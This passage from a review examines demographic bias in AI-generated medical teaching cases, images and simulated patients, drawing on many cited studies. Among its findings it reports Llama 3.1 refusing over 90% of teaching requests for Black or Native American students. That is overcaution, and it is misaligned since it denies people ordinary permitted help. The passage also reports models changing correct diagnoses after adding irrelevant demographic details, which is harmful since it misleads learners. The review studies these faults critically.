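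### Generated pictures

Teachers also illustrate cases with image generators, which have a different skew. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) made 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases, using generators from Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and Midjourney. Two people independently judged each patient's sex, age group, race or ethnicity, and weight.

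White people made up 87% of Adobe's patients, 78% of Midjourney's, 68% of Microsoft's and 28% of Meta's, compared with 20% in the pooled data on real patients. The 20% baseline evidently reflects a worldwide mix, so a European or American school would find smaller gaps. Between 88% and 96% of the patients looked normal in weight, compared with 63% of the general population, though weight is hard to judge from a face. The overall balance of men and women was about right.

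The patients' age, sex and race all fit the disease in only two combinations of disease and generator, both involving Meta's. Adobe's and Meta's generators even produced women with prostate cancer and men with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that the developers may have corrected for gender bias without accounting for the disease.

Text models tend to exaggerate the link between a disease and a demographic group, while image generators often seem not to reflect it. This is probably because image generators learn mainly from ordinary photographs, few of which show actual patients, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about who gets which disease. A teacher who asks for a case of sarcoidosis and then separately for a picture of "a patient with sarcoidosis" could easily get a Black woman in the text and a white woman in the picture.

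Students learning about skin disease have to learn what it looks like. Veenhuizen and O'Malley describe an earlier project in which O'Malley and others generated pictures of psoriasis, and only 1% of those from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 showed darker skin. Medical textbooks also underrepresent darker skin, and generated pictures won't fill that gap unless the teacher asks for dark skin and checks that the rash looks right.

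Pictures of doctors are skewed as well. Sutera, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Medicine*, made 1,900 pictures of American doctors in 19 specialties with DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022. Women were significantly underrepresented in 12 specialties compared with doctors now in training. Compared with all working doctors, they were underrepresented in six specialties and overrepresented in seven, so the result depends heavily on whether the pictures should resemble today's profession or the one students are about to join. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, which tested three generators on critical-care doctors, also found that none matched the real workforce. Its raters often disagreed about the adults in the pictures, so counts of race in generated images depend partly on who rates them.

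## Can a better prompt template prevent biased cases?

A template can control who the patients are, as long as the model doesn't choose them. It has much less control over how the model portrays them, and general instructions to be fair or diverse have sometimes made things worse. Templates are also very common. In 57 of the 72 studies in *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, researchers fixed the output format or gave the model a template.

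### One chest-pain template, five ways

Suppose a teacher writes this prompt template: "Write an exam vignette about a {age}-year-old patient with crushing chest pain. The diagnosis is a heart attack." Software fills in a different age each time.

The wording specifies the patient's age, main symptom and diagnosis, and leaves the sex, ethnicity, job and habits to the model. It also assumes that heart attacks cause crushing pain. Many patients describe it that way, but others report pressure, tightness or mainly breathlessness. Because "crushing" is part of the fixed text, it will appear in nearly every vignette. A student who has read fifty of them may be slow to suspect a heart attack in a patient who describes it differently.

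That word needs its own correction, whatever the teacher does about identity. For identity, the teacher has five obvious options:

| Approach | Change to the template |
|---|---|
| Demand demographics | Add "Include complete demographic information." |
| Leave identity open | Add nothing |
| Draw identity outside the model | Replace "patient" with "{ethnicity} {sex}" and fill both slots from a table |
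| Omit identity | Add "Do not mention sex, ethnicity or occupation." |
| Warn the model | Add "Avoid stereotypes and include diverse patients." |

No published experiment appears to have compared all five on the same teaching case, so the evidence for each comes from different tasks.

### Demanding demographics or leaving them open

If the template requires demographics, every vignette should state the patient's sex and ethnicity, so a reviewer can count them. It can't make the mix realistic, because the model still determines each patient's demographics. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reused the prompts from the GPT-4 experiment on invented patients, one of which reads "Please include complete demographic information and past medical history." In the responses from OLMo, a small open model, too many of the patients with sarcoidosis and multiple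 sclerosis were women.

Andrew and Montalbano used a similar template, "Write a USMLE-style vignette on [condition], including demographic information", for five genetic conditions. They ran it ten times per condition in March 2024 and ten times in May. Every patient came from the group that textbooks associate with the condition.

The phrase "USMLE-style" may have contributed. When Andrew and Montalbano asked ChatGPT where sickle cell disease is common, it named sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East, India and parts of the Mediterranean. When they asked about sickle cell disease in USMLE questions, it named African Americans. This was a single informal check, but it suggests that a phrase meant to set the format can also influence who the patient is.

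If the teacher's prompt doesn't specify the patient's identity, the model will probably still state the patient's sex, as exam conventions require, but may not mention ethnicity. The reviewer then has less demographic information to count, and the model's bias is unchanged.

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models assign each sex to a patient whose sex isn't stated. Clinicians wrote 50 vignettes across 44 specialties, designed so that the patient's sex shouldn't affect the initial diagnosis. Four models were given versions that didn't mention sex and had to answer "male" or "female", ten times per vignette. At the middle of three temperature settings, GPT-4o mini answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%.

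The patterns within specialties are much stronger than these averages. All four models labelled every cardiology case male and every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology case female. Most specialties had only one or two vignettes, so the result for any one specialty is weak evidence, but the agreement between models is notable.

The researchers then allowed the models to abstain. GPT-4o mini abstained in every answer, Claude in 84%, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%. Much of the original skew therefore depended on a response format that forced a choice.

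A required field in a template forces the same choice. *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* describes a working case generator whose template requires every case name to follow the form "{age}-year-old {gender} {occupation}". Every patient must therefore have a gender and a job, whether or not either matters. The template could easily accept "not stated" as a value, but DeepSeek's results suggest that some models would still guess fairly often.

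Raising the temperature setting is a poor substitute for a better template, because it had no overall effect on which sex the models assigned or how often they abstained. It also added almost nothing to the differences between models. Tsintsiper and colleagues report that the effect of temperature differed by model, but their test statistic was 364.8 for all twelve combinations of model and temperature, compared with 363.6 for the four models alone.

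### Drawing the patient outside the model

In *Using artificial intelligence to create diverse and inclusive medical case vignettes*, Michiel Bakkum and colleagues in Amsterdam tried to control patient identity much more closely. They used GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, to write cases for teaching students to prescribe medicines.

Several simpler methods failed first. In earlier work, randomising every characteristic independently by computer produced impossible patients, such as a pregnant 70-year-old. A single long prompt for complete cases gave too little diversity, and ChatGPT tended to ignore parts of long prompts. Having ChatGPT build a table of patients one column at a time then gave more variety, but it sometimes stopped following the original request and linked characteristics in stereotyped ways, such as giving cooks a high body mass index and making French patients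 wine connoisseurs.

Their final method used eight short prompts to build a set of 30 patients:

1. Names, genders and ethnicities that reflect the diversity of Amsterdam, with four trans or nonbinary patients.
2. Ages from 18 to 98, occupations and subcultures, including pensioners and people without jobs.
3. Height, weight, lifestyle and use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs, with body sizes from thin to morbidly obese.
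4. A medical history drawn from lists of conditions and suited to the patient's age and gender.
5. Current medicines, limited to those available in the Netherlands.
6. Drug allergies, pregnancy and breastfeeding.
7. Disabilities and poor kidney function, each in one patient out of ten.
8. A description of the patient to paste into an image generator.

The method keeps characteristics together when they depend on each other, such as name, gender and ethnicity, and separates those that ChatGPT had linked through stereotypes, such as job and weight. Many of the detailed instructions counter ChatGPT's defaults. For example, it mostly produced patients between 20 and 60 when given no age range, and patients of healthy weight when given no instructions about weight.

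The finished cases don't state ethnicity. Students see a name and a generated photograph and have to notice their own assumptions, as they would in a clinic. All patients in a set have similar complaints, so a class can discuss how each patient's characteristics affect treatment.

Bakkum and colleagues could make 30 cases in about an hour, including formatting and manual checks. They judged the results by their own observation and left a formal evaluation, including students' reactions, for later. Their account is a useful record of what went wrong and how they responded, but it doesn't measure how much bias the method removed.

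It also left teachers with a lot to check. ChatGPT miscalculated body mass index, prescribed drugs to patients who were allergic to them and didn't always follow the requested mix of genders and ethnicities. Teachers also had to check medical histories, drug interactions and local availability, then choose the best of four photographs for each patient. An hour for 30 cases is two minutes per case, which seems very little time for all this.

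Some patients were possible but odd. A 61-year-old Moroccan man was called Mohamed van der Berg, although most Moroccan men of his age in the Netherlands are first-generation migrants, who rarely have Dutch surnames. In a case about a skin infection, a pregnant woman drank 1.8 units of alcohol a day, a detail that could easily distract students from the infection.

Other departures from reality were deliberate choices in the template. Four of the 30 patients (13%) were trans or nonbinary, far above their share of the population. The template also specified that 40% of patients aged 18 to 46 who could be pregnant were either pregnant or breastfeeding, to give students practice in prescribing for them. Both choices are defensible for a teaching set, but a teacher who reuses the prompts should know about them.

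Current models would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes than GPT-3.5, but asking a model to "randomize" is still risky. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. Asking for 30 patients in one table probably helps, since the model can use the patients it has already written as context, but a spreadsheet gives the teacher exact control.

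For the chest-pain template, the teacher could prepare a table in which each row is one plausible patient, with age, sex and ethnicity already combined. Drawing whole rows avoids implausible combinations such as a pregnant 70-year-old. If 40% of the rows are women, 50 random draws will give about 20 women, but anything from 13 to 27 would be unsurprising. Shuffling a fixed list of 20 women and 30 men gives exactly 20 women. The teacher still has to decide whether 40% is the right target.

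The table also can't control how the model uses the identity it receives. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), putting a demographic label before a medical question changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%), even though the clinical facts stayed the same. MedGemma, a medical model, changed its answers least often, but 47 of the 68 changes that the researchers could classify by direction were towards more aggressive care. The labels were deliberately artificial, so the rate doesn't predict how often answers would change on ordinary exam questions.

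Tsintsiper and colleagues similarly asked models for the five most likely diagnoses for male and female versions of each vignette. At the middle temperature, the two lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of this was probably random variation, since the lists overlapped less at higher temperatures, and the researchers report no comparison between two runs for the same sex.

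The teacher can avoid much of this problem by having the model write the vignette and answer without specifying the patient's identity. After checking both, the teacher can use software to add each identity from the table, so every version has the same symptoms and answer. This works for a straightforward heart attack, but a case in which pregnancy or sex affects treatment needs a separate check.

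### Leaving identity out

Leaving out the patient's identity details should remove labels that lead students to guess, and the diagnosis in a typical heart attack vignette doesn't depend on them. This won't work for every case, because a student choosing a drug for a 30-year-old may need to know whether the patient could be pregnant.

The instruction also doesn't guarantee that readers will picture the patient neutrally. The models in the sex-assignment experiment labelled every cardiology case male even though the text didn't specify a sex, and students may well make the same assumption. If the teacher omits identity from every item, students get no practice with the variety of patients they will meet.

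### Telling the model to avoid stereotypes

A general warning is the easiest change to make and has some support. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* concludes that prompt changes showed promise in the studies it reviewed. Yang, Gu and others also found that prompts reduced stigmatising terms in models' written reasoning. Changing which patients a model invents is harder, because a warning may replace one typical patient with another. For example, a model told to "avoid stereotypes" could make the heart attack patient a woman in all 50 vignettes.

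Andrew and Montalbano's experiment shows how far a correction can overshoot. After the first set of vignettes, they asked ChatGPT how common each condition was outside the expected group, then told it to use that information in new vignettes. The expected group's share fell from 100% to 25% for sickle cell disease, 20% for cystic fibrosis, 15% for Tay-Sachs disease and zero for beta-thalassaemia. For the fifth condition, an enzyme deficiency common in East Asia, it fell only to 90%.

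For sickle cell disease, the correction made the cases less realistic. The researchers cite US figures of one affected baby in 350 Black newborns and one in 2,070 newborns overall. If about one in seven US newborns is Black, around 85% of affected babies are Black. The first prompt therefore overrepresented Black patients by about 15 percentage points, and the second underrepresented them by about 60. The shares are rough because each prompt produced only 20 vignettes, but the 60-point gap is far too large to be chance.

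The replacement patients mostly came from groups that ChatGPT had just mentioned in its answer about incidence. The follow-up question worked much like a supplied document. It gave the model new material to copy but no guidance on how often to use each group. Asking directly for a realistic mix may not work either, since the five models in Xing and Gouliev's experiment were given that instruction and still produced badly skewed cases.

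Models can also overcorrect by adding irrelevant details about identity. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) added one sentence about equity to medical exam questions and collected 376,000 responses from 47 models under four conditions. With the equity sentence, the share of responses that added demographic details missing from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. A nonsense sentence had no effect, and the equity sentence typically produced 18 times as many additions as a neutral one of similar length. The rate ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity sentence was worded.

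In one example, a 40-year-old woman had painless neck swelling and signs of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, a temporary inflammation of the thyroid. When the prompt also told it to account for disparities affecting minorities, it discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and switched to an incorrect diagnosis.

Such harm was rare. Of the additions, 91% were general statements about populations rather than descriptions of the patient. The researchers judged that an added detail changed the answer in 2.4% of all responses to the equity prompts, almost always to a wrong one, but overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. Either the equity sentence improved some other answers, or the models would have got some of the affected questions wrong anyway. Better models also added demographic details. The group that included GPT-5 and Claude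 Sonnet 4.6 did so in 49% of responses, compared with 19% for models specially trained on medicine.

Mardian and Liu tested models that answered questions, and a model writing a case has even more freedom to add details. A remark about disparities might be useful in the explanation of an exam answer, but the instruction that prompted it could also produce a vignette in which the patient's ethnicity appears in the first line and has no bearing on the rest of the case.

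Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, compared three prompts on difficult clinical cases that differed only in the patient's gender and ethnicity. One simply asked the question, one added an instruction to avoid bias, and one added both that instruction and a request to reason step by step. No prompt was consistently best. The changes in accuracy from the plain prompt, in percentage points, were:

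| Model | Instruction: men | Instruction: women | Instruction and reasoning: men | Instruction and reasoning: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | −3.8 | −3.9 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.5 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 | −0.5 | −2.1 | −0.4 | −2.1 |

With GPT-4 Turbo, the instruction alone made results more even across ethnic groups on one measure, but it lowered accuracy for both men and women. Adding reasoning restored accuracy for men but not fully for women. These models are old and many of the changes are small, so the results mainly show that a school needs to retest a prompt when it switches models.

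*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports more encouraging results for reasoning. Step-by-step prompts seemed to reduce differences by race and sex in models' diagnoses without significantly changing accuracy. But reasoning may not help a model choose patients, and Docking and colleagues suspected that it makes the skew in those choices worse.

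### Templates that describe the learner

Some templates describe the student as well as the patient, so that the model can adapt its explanation. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of template outside medicine. In simplified form, the template read, "You are teaching a {characteristic} student about {subject}," and then asked for an explanation suited to the student's experience and prior knowledge. The characteristics covered race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income.

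In one task, nine models chose between ready-made explanations at different levels of difficulty. In another, models wrote their own, and the researchers estimated the school grade needed to read them. For each characteristic, they calculated z = (F − m) / σ, where F is the average level for that characteristic, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation across related characteristics, such as all the income levels. One bias score was the average absolute value of z, and the other was the gap between the highest and lowest z.

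The models treated students differently in every category, with the highest bias scores for income and disability. But the scores are a poor guide to the size of the difference. If a category had only two labels, their z scores would be −1 and +1 whether their average reading levels were grades 10.0 and 10.1 or grades 6 and 14.

The explanations themselves are easier to interpret. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student using the example of swapping apples for oranges, while its explanation for a high-income student suggested that the student might be involved in international business. It described plumbing to a Christian student as a way to look after God's gifts. All the main models often answered Hispanic students in Spanish, although the prompt was in English. Some biases contradicted the usual stereotypes. For example, GPT-4o chose harder texts for disabled students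 than for others.

Llama 3.1 overcorrected in another way, with a safeguard against stereotyping that would have left some students without an explanation. In the task with ready-made explanations, it refused more than 90% of requests for students described as "black" or "native american", compared with under 20% for every other characteristic.

The template makes these results more likely because the model must match a student's prior knowledge but is given only an identity. A medical school could instead fill the slot with relevant information, such as "second-year student who confused a heart attack with acid reflux in the last quiz". It should also leave out the student's name, since Weissburg and colleagues cite evidence that models infer identity from names. Nobody appears to have tested learner-identity templates with medical students.

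### Why a template's faults spread

Suppose ten teachers each write 20 heart attack cases by hand, and one of them always describes the pain as crushing. The fault appears in 20 of the 200 cases, and students also read 180 cases from teachers with other habits. If all ten use a template with "crushing" in its fixed text, the fault appears in all 200. Bias also repeats across cases when the template leaves a choice to the model and the model favors one option. Veenhuizen and O'Malley ran one prompt 250 times and got a group made up almost entirely of men.

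People can also keep using a template after its author has stopped checking it. Kim and colleagues recommend custom versions of ChatGPT that store instructions, sources and format rules, so that staff don't have to enter them each time. This keeps items consistent, but other staff may then generate hundreds of items from wording they have never read. Checking that wording before anyone uses it is therefore worth more effort than checking any single case.

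A template is also easy to correct, because changing one line changes every later item. But items already in the question bank keep the old fault, and rewriting one doesn't fix the others. To find the others, the school needs to have recorded which template version and model produced each item.

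## What happens when a generated script directs a simulated patient?

A model playing a simulated patient generates its replies during the interview, whereas a vignette is finished before the student reads it. For each reply, the model receives the conversation so far and a script covering the patient's history, habits and manner. If a model also wrote the script, that generated text is the reference material for the role-play. Bias in the script can then carry over into the conversation, as bias in a textbook page could, and the model can introduce other biases as it improvises.

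*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a system of this kind for a psychotherapy course. Writing a new patient for each week's topic was too much work for a teaching assistant, so the researchers had a model draft the patients from the class readings and assignments. An OpenAI voice model then played them. Besides facts about the patient, its prompts included acting directions, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation or sounding close to tears. The researchers tested each patient in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, then made the voice more expressive and more consistent with the patient's age and gender. These changes could correct a voice that sounds too young for an old man, but they could also make a woman sound more stereotypical, and neither effect would show in a written transcript.

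No script covers every question a student might ask, and ChatGPT sometimes went beyond its script in the Australian study. If a student asks who the patient lives with and the script doesn't specify, the model has to invent an answer, perhaps based only on the patient's age, sex or job.

Medical schools are already trying AI-simulated patients with students. Yanagita and Uehara (2026), in *Medical Interview Performance Using an AI-Based Standardized Patient*, had 48 students in Japan interview patients with depression and appendicitis, played once by GPT-4o in a text chat and once by a physician. Specialists rated the students' interviews slightly higher with the physician (23.9 against 22.7), but the students were about equally satisfied with both. AI patients appeal partly for their variety because, as *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* points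 out, actors can't represent the full social range of patients. But satisfaction scores don't measure whether a model portrays those patients as individuals or as stereotypes.

### An audit of HIV-prevention interviews

*AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an audit of scriptwriting and role-play that researchers posted in September 2026 on medRxiv, a site for medical preprints. The simulated patients were screened for pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. A doctor deciding whether to offer PrEP has to ask about sexual behaviour, and can easily assume the answers instead. *Assumptions about patients seeking PrEP* (Bunting, Feinstein and colleagues, 2022) links clinicians' assumptions about these patients to unequal prescribing.

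The researchers varied six demographic factors, including sexual orientation and education, in 216 combinations. They ran 4,320 conversations, an average of 20 per combination, and asked the simulated patients a fixed set of questions.

Anal sex, which carries a higher risk of HIV than other kinds of sex, appeared in 100% of gay men's cases, 83% of bisexual men's and 3% of heterosexual men's. Yesil calls this an exaggeration of clinical reality but gives no survey figures for comparison. Even without them, the extremes are implausible, because some gay men don't have anal sex and it is far from rare among heterosexual couples. At these rates, a student who interviewed ten heterosexual men would have a 74% chance of never hearing about it, but would hear about it from every gay man. The student could reasonably conclude that asking about orientation is enough. Yesil worries that such a student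 won't learn to screen a patient who seems low-risk but might need PrEP.

The six factors together explained 32% of the variance in "composite sexual risk", which appears to mean the patient's risk after scriptwriting and role-play combined. Some of that may be realistic, since HIV risk does differ between groups, so we would need a comparable figure for real patients before calling all of it bias.

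Education was an even stronger predictor of the socioeconomic status that the model assigned, with an adjusted R² of 0.59 (the share of variation explained, corrected for the number of predictors). Education and status are also linked in real life, but a student may need practice with a graduate who can't afford a prescription, and a model that ties the two closely will rarely generate such a patient.

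### How two biases can cancel out

The researchers analysed the written scripts and the live role-play separately. They also compared role-plays based on generated scripts with role-plays based on control cases, where the script presumably did not vary with the patient's demographics. The model had to improvise its answers to nine probe questions. Demographics predicted the answers to five of the nine when the model worked from generated scripts, and to two when it worked from control cases.

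The two that remained suggest that the model stereotypes patients while improvising, even without cues from the script. This is fairly weak evidence, because nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or more false positives about 7% of the time. The rise from two to five suggests that details in the script also influence answers that the script doesn't contain. For example, if the model has already written that a patient is poor, it may improvise an answer about missed appointments to match.

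The model wrote scripts in which women drank more alcohol, but in role-play it portrayed women as drinking less. The two biases cancelled out in the finished conversations, which is why it matters to measure them separately.

Yesil doesn't give the amounts, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the scripts give men an average of 8 drinks a week and women 12, and the model plays down the women's drinking by 4, perhaps by answering "just the odd glass" when a student asks about weekends:

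| Drinks per week | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the script | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Change during role-play | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| What the student hears | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| What the student hears if the school corrects only the scripts | 8 | 4 | −4 |

A reviewer who reads only transcripts will see no difference between men and women and approve the simulator. The gap in the transcripts is the gap in the scripts plus the gap that role-play adds, so a total of zero could mean that both gaps are zero or that two opposite gaps of any size, such as +10 and −10, cancel out. Collecting more transcripts would give a more precise estimate of the total but would not show the size of either gap.

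When two errors cancel, students don't hear either one, but correcting only one exposes the other. As the last row of the table shows, a school that corrected its scripts would create a gap between men and women that students hadn't heard before. If the school instead kept its scripts and switched to a role-play model without the bias, the gap would run the other way, with women reporting 4 more drinks than men. The hidden script can also affect marks. If an examiner checks a student's notes against the script, a student who correctly writes down a woman's answer of 8 drinks will lose a mark for not writing 12.

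The same two biases may also fail to cancel in an individual conversation. If a script states that a woman has 12 drinks a week, the model has little room to play down her drinking, while a vaguer script gives it plenty of room. When both biases point the same way, they add up. The transcripts would then show a large gap, but the reviewer wouldn't know whether to rewrite the scripts or change the role-play instructions.

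To separate the two, a school can compare the scripts for male and female patients directly, then have the model play one script several times as a man and several times as a woman. Any consistent difference between those performances comes from the role-play. This counterfactual test needs a script that makes sense for both sexes, so it wouldn't work for a case that depends on pregnancy.

### One scenario and fixed questions

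The audit covers a single scenario in which sexual orientation and sexual behaviour are central, so stereotypes about them were unusually likely to appear. The percentages may be very different for patients with appendicitis or asthma. They may also depend on the model, which Yesil's summary does not name, since the skew in written vignettes has varied a great deal between models.

Because the questions were fixed, they couldn't account for differences between the answers. But real students decide what to ask. A student who expects a gay man to be at risk may question him more closely, and the model may respond by inventing more risky behaviour. Another may never ask a heterosexual man about anal sex, in which case the 3% figure hardly matters. The audit measured only how the simulator behaves, so it can't show what students would learn from it.

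The next step is to repeat the audit with other conditions. *Combating gender bias in generative large language models* offers a sensible way to choose them. The study examined GPT-4 as a simulated patient for history-taking practice. Its researchers first searched the literature for areas of medicine with known inequalities between men and women, then wrote a prompt for the patient.

### Patients who are too typical

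Other recent evidence suggests that simulated patients lack variety. In *Synthetic Patient–Physician Conversations Simulated by Large Language Models*, models wrote 40 plastic surgery conversations from prompts that didn't specify the patient's gender. All 40 patients were women between 25 and 65. Men, children and older people have plastic surgery too, including reconstruction after injuries.

Simulated patients can also be too typical in their symptoms. *The Average Patient* (2026) starts from the idea of an information budget, in which the contents of the prompt limit how much simulated patients can differ from one another. The paper predicts that a model given only a persona will answer each question at the level typical of the patient's condition and severity. Its experiments with simulated psychiatric patients supported this.

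On a questionnaire that scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3, one patient can reach a total of 12 with four severe symptoms and no others, while another reaches it with mild or moderate trouble with all nine. A model given only the condition and the total will tend to make both patients resemble the average of everyone who scored 12. Students would then get little practice in finding out which symptoms a patient has. Longer scripts should help by adding information, but a model that writes them may add typical details there too.

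A similar problem affects how well simulated patients understand their doctors. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* had four models play patients reading hospital discharge documents. The models were least reliable for groups whose members varied most in their real answers. They tended to reproduce how well men, highly educated people and people who rarely use health care understood the text. This wasn't a teaching exercise, but the results are worrying for communication training. A student who explains a treatment badly to a simulated patient with little schooling may get a reply that shows perfect understanding, and conclude that the explanation worked.

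### Safeguards for the script and the performance

*Digital Standardized Patients* (Jia and Qi, 2026), a conceptual framework from a teaching hospital in Shanghai, proposes the fullest set of safeguards. In its system, a teacher enters a department, a diagnosis and a communication task, and the software inserts these into a template for a personality type, such as anxious or angry. The model then infers what the patient believes about the illness, what worries them and what they want from the conversation. Teachers can also set characteristics such as the patient's age, occupation and education.

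That inference is an obvious place for stereotypes to enter. If the teacher specifies a farmer with little schooling, the model has to work out what such a farmer fears and how he talks. Jia and Qi warn that models may stereotype patients by region, age, education or disease, and they suggest several forms of oversight:

- Teachers regularly sample the patient's replies and check whether they are accurate, appropriate and consistent.
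- The software flags conversations with possible problems, such as unsafe medical advice.
- Students mark replies that seem unrealistic or problematic.
- Teachers who find a recurring fault adjust the prompt, or have a person take over the replies.

Jia and Qi also want experts in medical humanities and cross-cultural communication to review samples regularly, giving priority to sensitive subjects such as reproductive decisions and end-of-life care.

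Most of these measures examine the conversation. They would probably catch crude stereotypes, but all of them could miss the alcohol biases, because each woman's answer is believable, the software has no unsafe advice to flag, and a student has no reason to find 8 drinks a week unrealistic. Jia and Qi present no data on whether the safeguards reduce stereotyping, and they describe the framework as a proposal for others to test.

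One of their recommendations, building Chinese norms of communication into the prompts, could backfire. They cite a comparison of 500 Chinese and 500 British patients in which the Chinese patients reported expressing less emotion and taking less part in decisions. Adapting a Western simulator to local patients makes sense, but a prompt that applies this average difference to every Chinese patient would repeat the mistake on Pearson's page about pain.

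*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes safeguards applied to the script. The researchers chose each patient's cultural identity independently of the diagnosis. They also told the generator to vary how closely patients from the same culture follow its traditions and how well they understand health information. A panel of 54 psychiatrists then audited every candidate scenario. The instruction to vary patients within a culture addresses the problem with Jia and Qi's norms well. Choosing identity independently of diagnosis is a more limited safeguard, because the HIV audit also combined its demographic factors systematically and the model still gave gay and heterosexual men very different sexual behaviour.

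Other designs restrict what the model can improvise. In *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) separate choosing which case facts to disclose from wording the reply. *VeriSim* (2026) describes software that checks every reply against the patient's record before sending it. The researchers built it to test medical AI, after noting that a model told to act forgetful may invent a timeline that contradicts the record.

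In the invented alcohol example, such a check should stop the model from reducing 12 drinks to 8. Students would then hear the script's bias in full, which is worse for them at first but much easier for a reviewer to notice. The check can't correct the script, and it can't assess a reply about a subject the record doesn't mention.

A school can also write scripts from real consultations instead of generating them. In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, researchers wrote scripts from the records, transcripts and videos of real consultations, and used the same scripts for student actors and a DeepSeek model. Real consultations can carry their own biases, and the researchers extracted common patterns of communication, which may have left out unusual patients. But sharing the scripts is also useful because any difference between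 the actors' and the model's portrayals must come from the performance.

People from the group that a simulator portrays can help with both the script and the performance. In SGIM's interview *Steven Allon, MD*, Allon describes working with transgender and gender-diverse people to build an AI patient for training in transgender care. In a 2025 pilot, community members judged that actors who aren't transgender should play such patients only in narrow circumstances. That restriction makes it hard to find enough actors, which is one reason to want a simulator, but a model has no experience of being transgender either. Community members would therefore need to hear how the model improvises as well as approve its script.

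## Do expert reviewers notice discriminatory content?

Expert reviewers notice some discriminatory content, but they miss much of it and rarely agree on which texts contain it. Very few projects have asked people to check generated teaching material for bias, and none seems to have inserted known faults to see how many reviewers would find. Much of the evidence comes instead from reviews of medical answers and of exam questions written by people.

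### A mock exam with no complaints

The most reassuring result comes from the University of Cologne, where neither expert reviewers nor exam takers reported any offensive or biased content in the questions they saw, some of which GPT-4o had written. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026) paired 24 questions by GPT-4o with 24 by specialists on the same topics in radiology, radiation oncology and nuclear medicine. In the summer of 2025, 82 medical students and 46 physicians took all 48 as a mock exam without knowing where each question came from. They averaged 67% on GPT-4o's questions and 65% on the specialists'. Four experts, also unaware of the questions' origins, rated 24 of them (half by GPT-4o) from 1 to 7 for qualities such as appropriateness and teaching value.

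Nobody appears to have asked the experts or the exam participants about bias, so their silence about it is weaker evidence than it seems. The experts had no rating scale for bias, only an optional comment box. In the exam study, participants had to answer each question and could also guess whether a human or AI had written it. They had about 90 seconds per question, which left little time to think about how it portrayed a patient.

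The questions also gave GPT-4o few opportunities to stereotype anyone. The published example asks about the aims of follow-up care after radiotherapy and doesn't mention a patient. Others used short clinical scenarios, but the researcher who ran the prompts had already checked every question for biased wording and other faults, such as ambiguity. The result suggests that screened questions on technical subjects rarely contain blatant bias, but it is poor evidence about vignettes on pain, addiction or sexual health.

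The four experts also disagreed about the general quality of the questions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, their agreement was 0.18 for whether a question was appropriate and 0.07 for its teaching value. They therefore seem unlikely to agree on whether a question contains a subtle stereotype.

### Plausible cases in a skewed set

A reviewer looking for bias can still approve every vignette in a badly skewed set. In the experiment on cardiovascular cases, 90% of GPT-4's patients with heart failure were men, compared with about half of real patients. But a single case about a man with heart failure is realistic, so a careful reviewer should give it a perfect score. If reviewers score every case this way, the average will be perfect despite the skew.

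A reviewer can notice the skew only by reading several cases of the same disease. In a batch of five, all the patients would be men 59% of the time at GPT-4's rate, but only 3% of the time at the real rate, so a reviewer who saw five men would have good reason to be suspicious. No reviewer would have that evidence if the cases went to five different reviewers, or if each reviewer got one case for each of twenty diseases.

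Reviewers may also expect the same kind of patient that the model typically generates. The US physicians who read otherwise identical lupus cases suspected lupus most often when the patient was a Black woman, so a set of ten lupus cases that all describe Black women might seem accurate to them. Medical training could make this kind of exaggeration harder to notice, even though it helps reviewers spot a wrong dose.

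### Physicians, equity experts and consumers

The most detailed comparison of reviewers used answers to health questions, not teaching material. Pfohl and colleagues recruited 11 physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 American consumers with no professional training in either field. All three groups judged Med-PaLM 2's answers to a set of 240 questions, made up of 140 ordinary medical questions and 100 hostile or slanted questions from the researchers' collection.

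For each answer, raters chose between no bias, minor bias and significant bias. Three physicians and three equity experts rated every answer, while each consumer rated three answers. The results for the 238 answers that all three groups rated were:

| Group | Answers that a majority considered biased | Individual ratings that reported bias | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 4 (1.7%) | 7.8% | 0.09 |
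| Health equity experts | 19 (8.0%) | 22.0% | 0.12 |
| Consumers | 50 (21.0%) | 42.9% | 0.02 |

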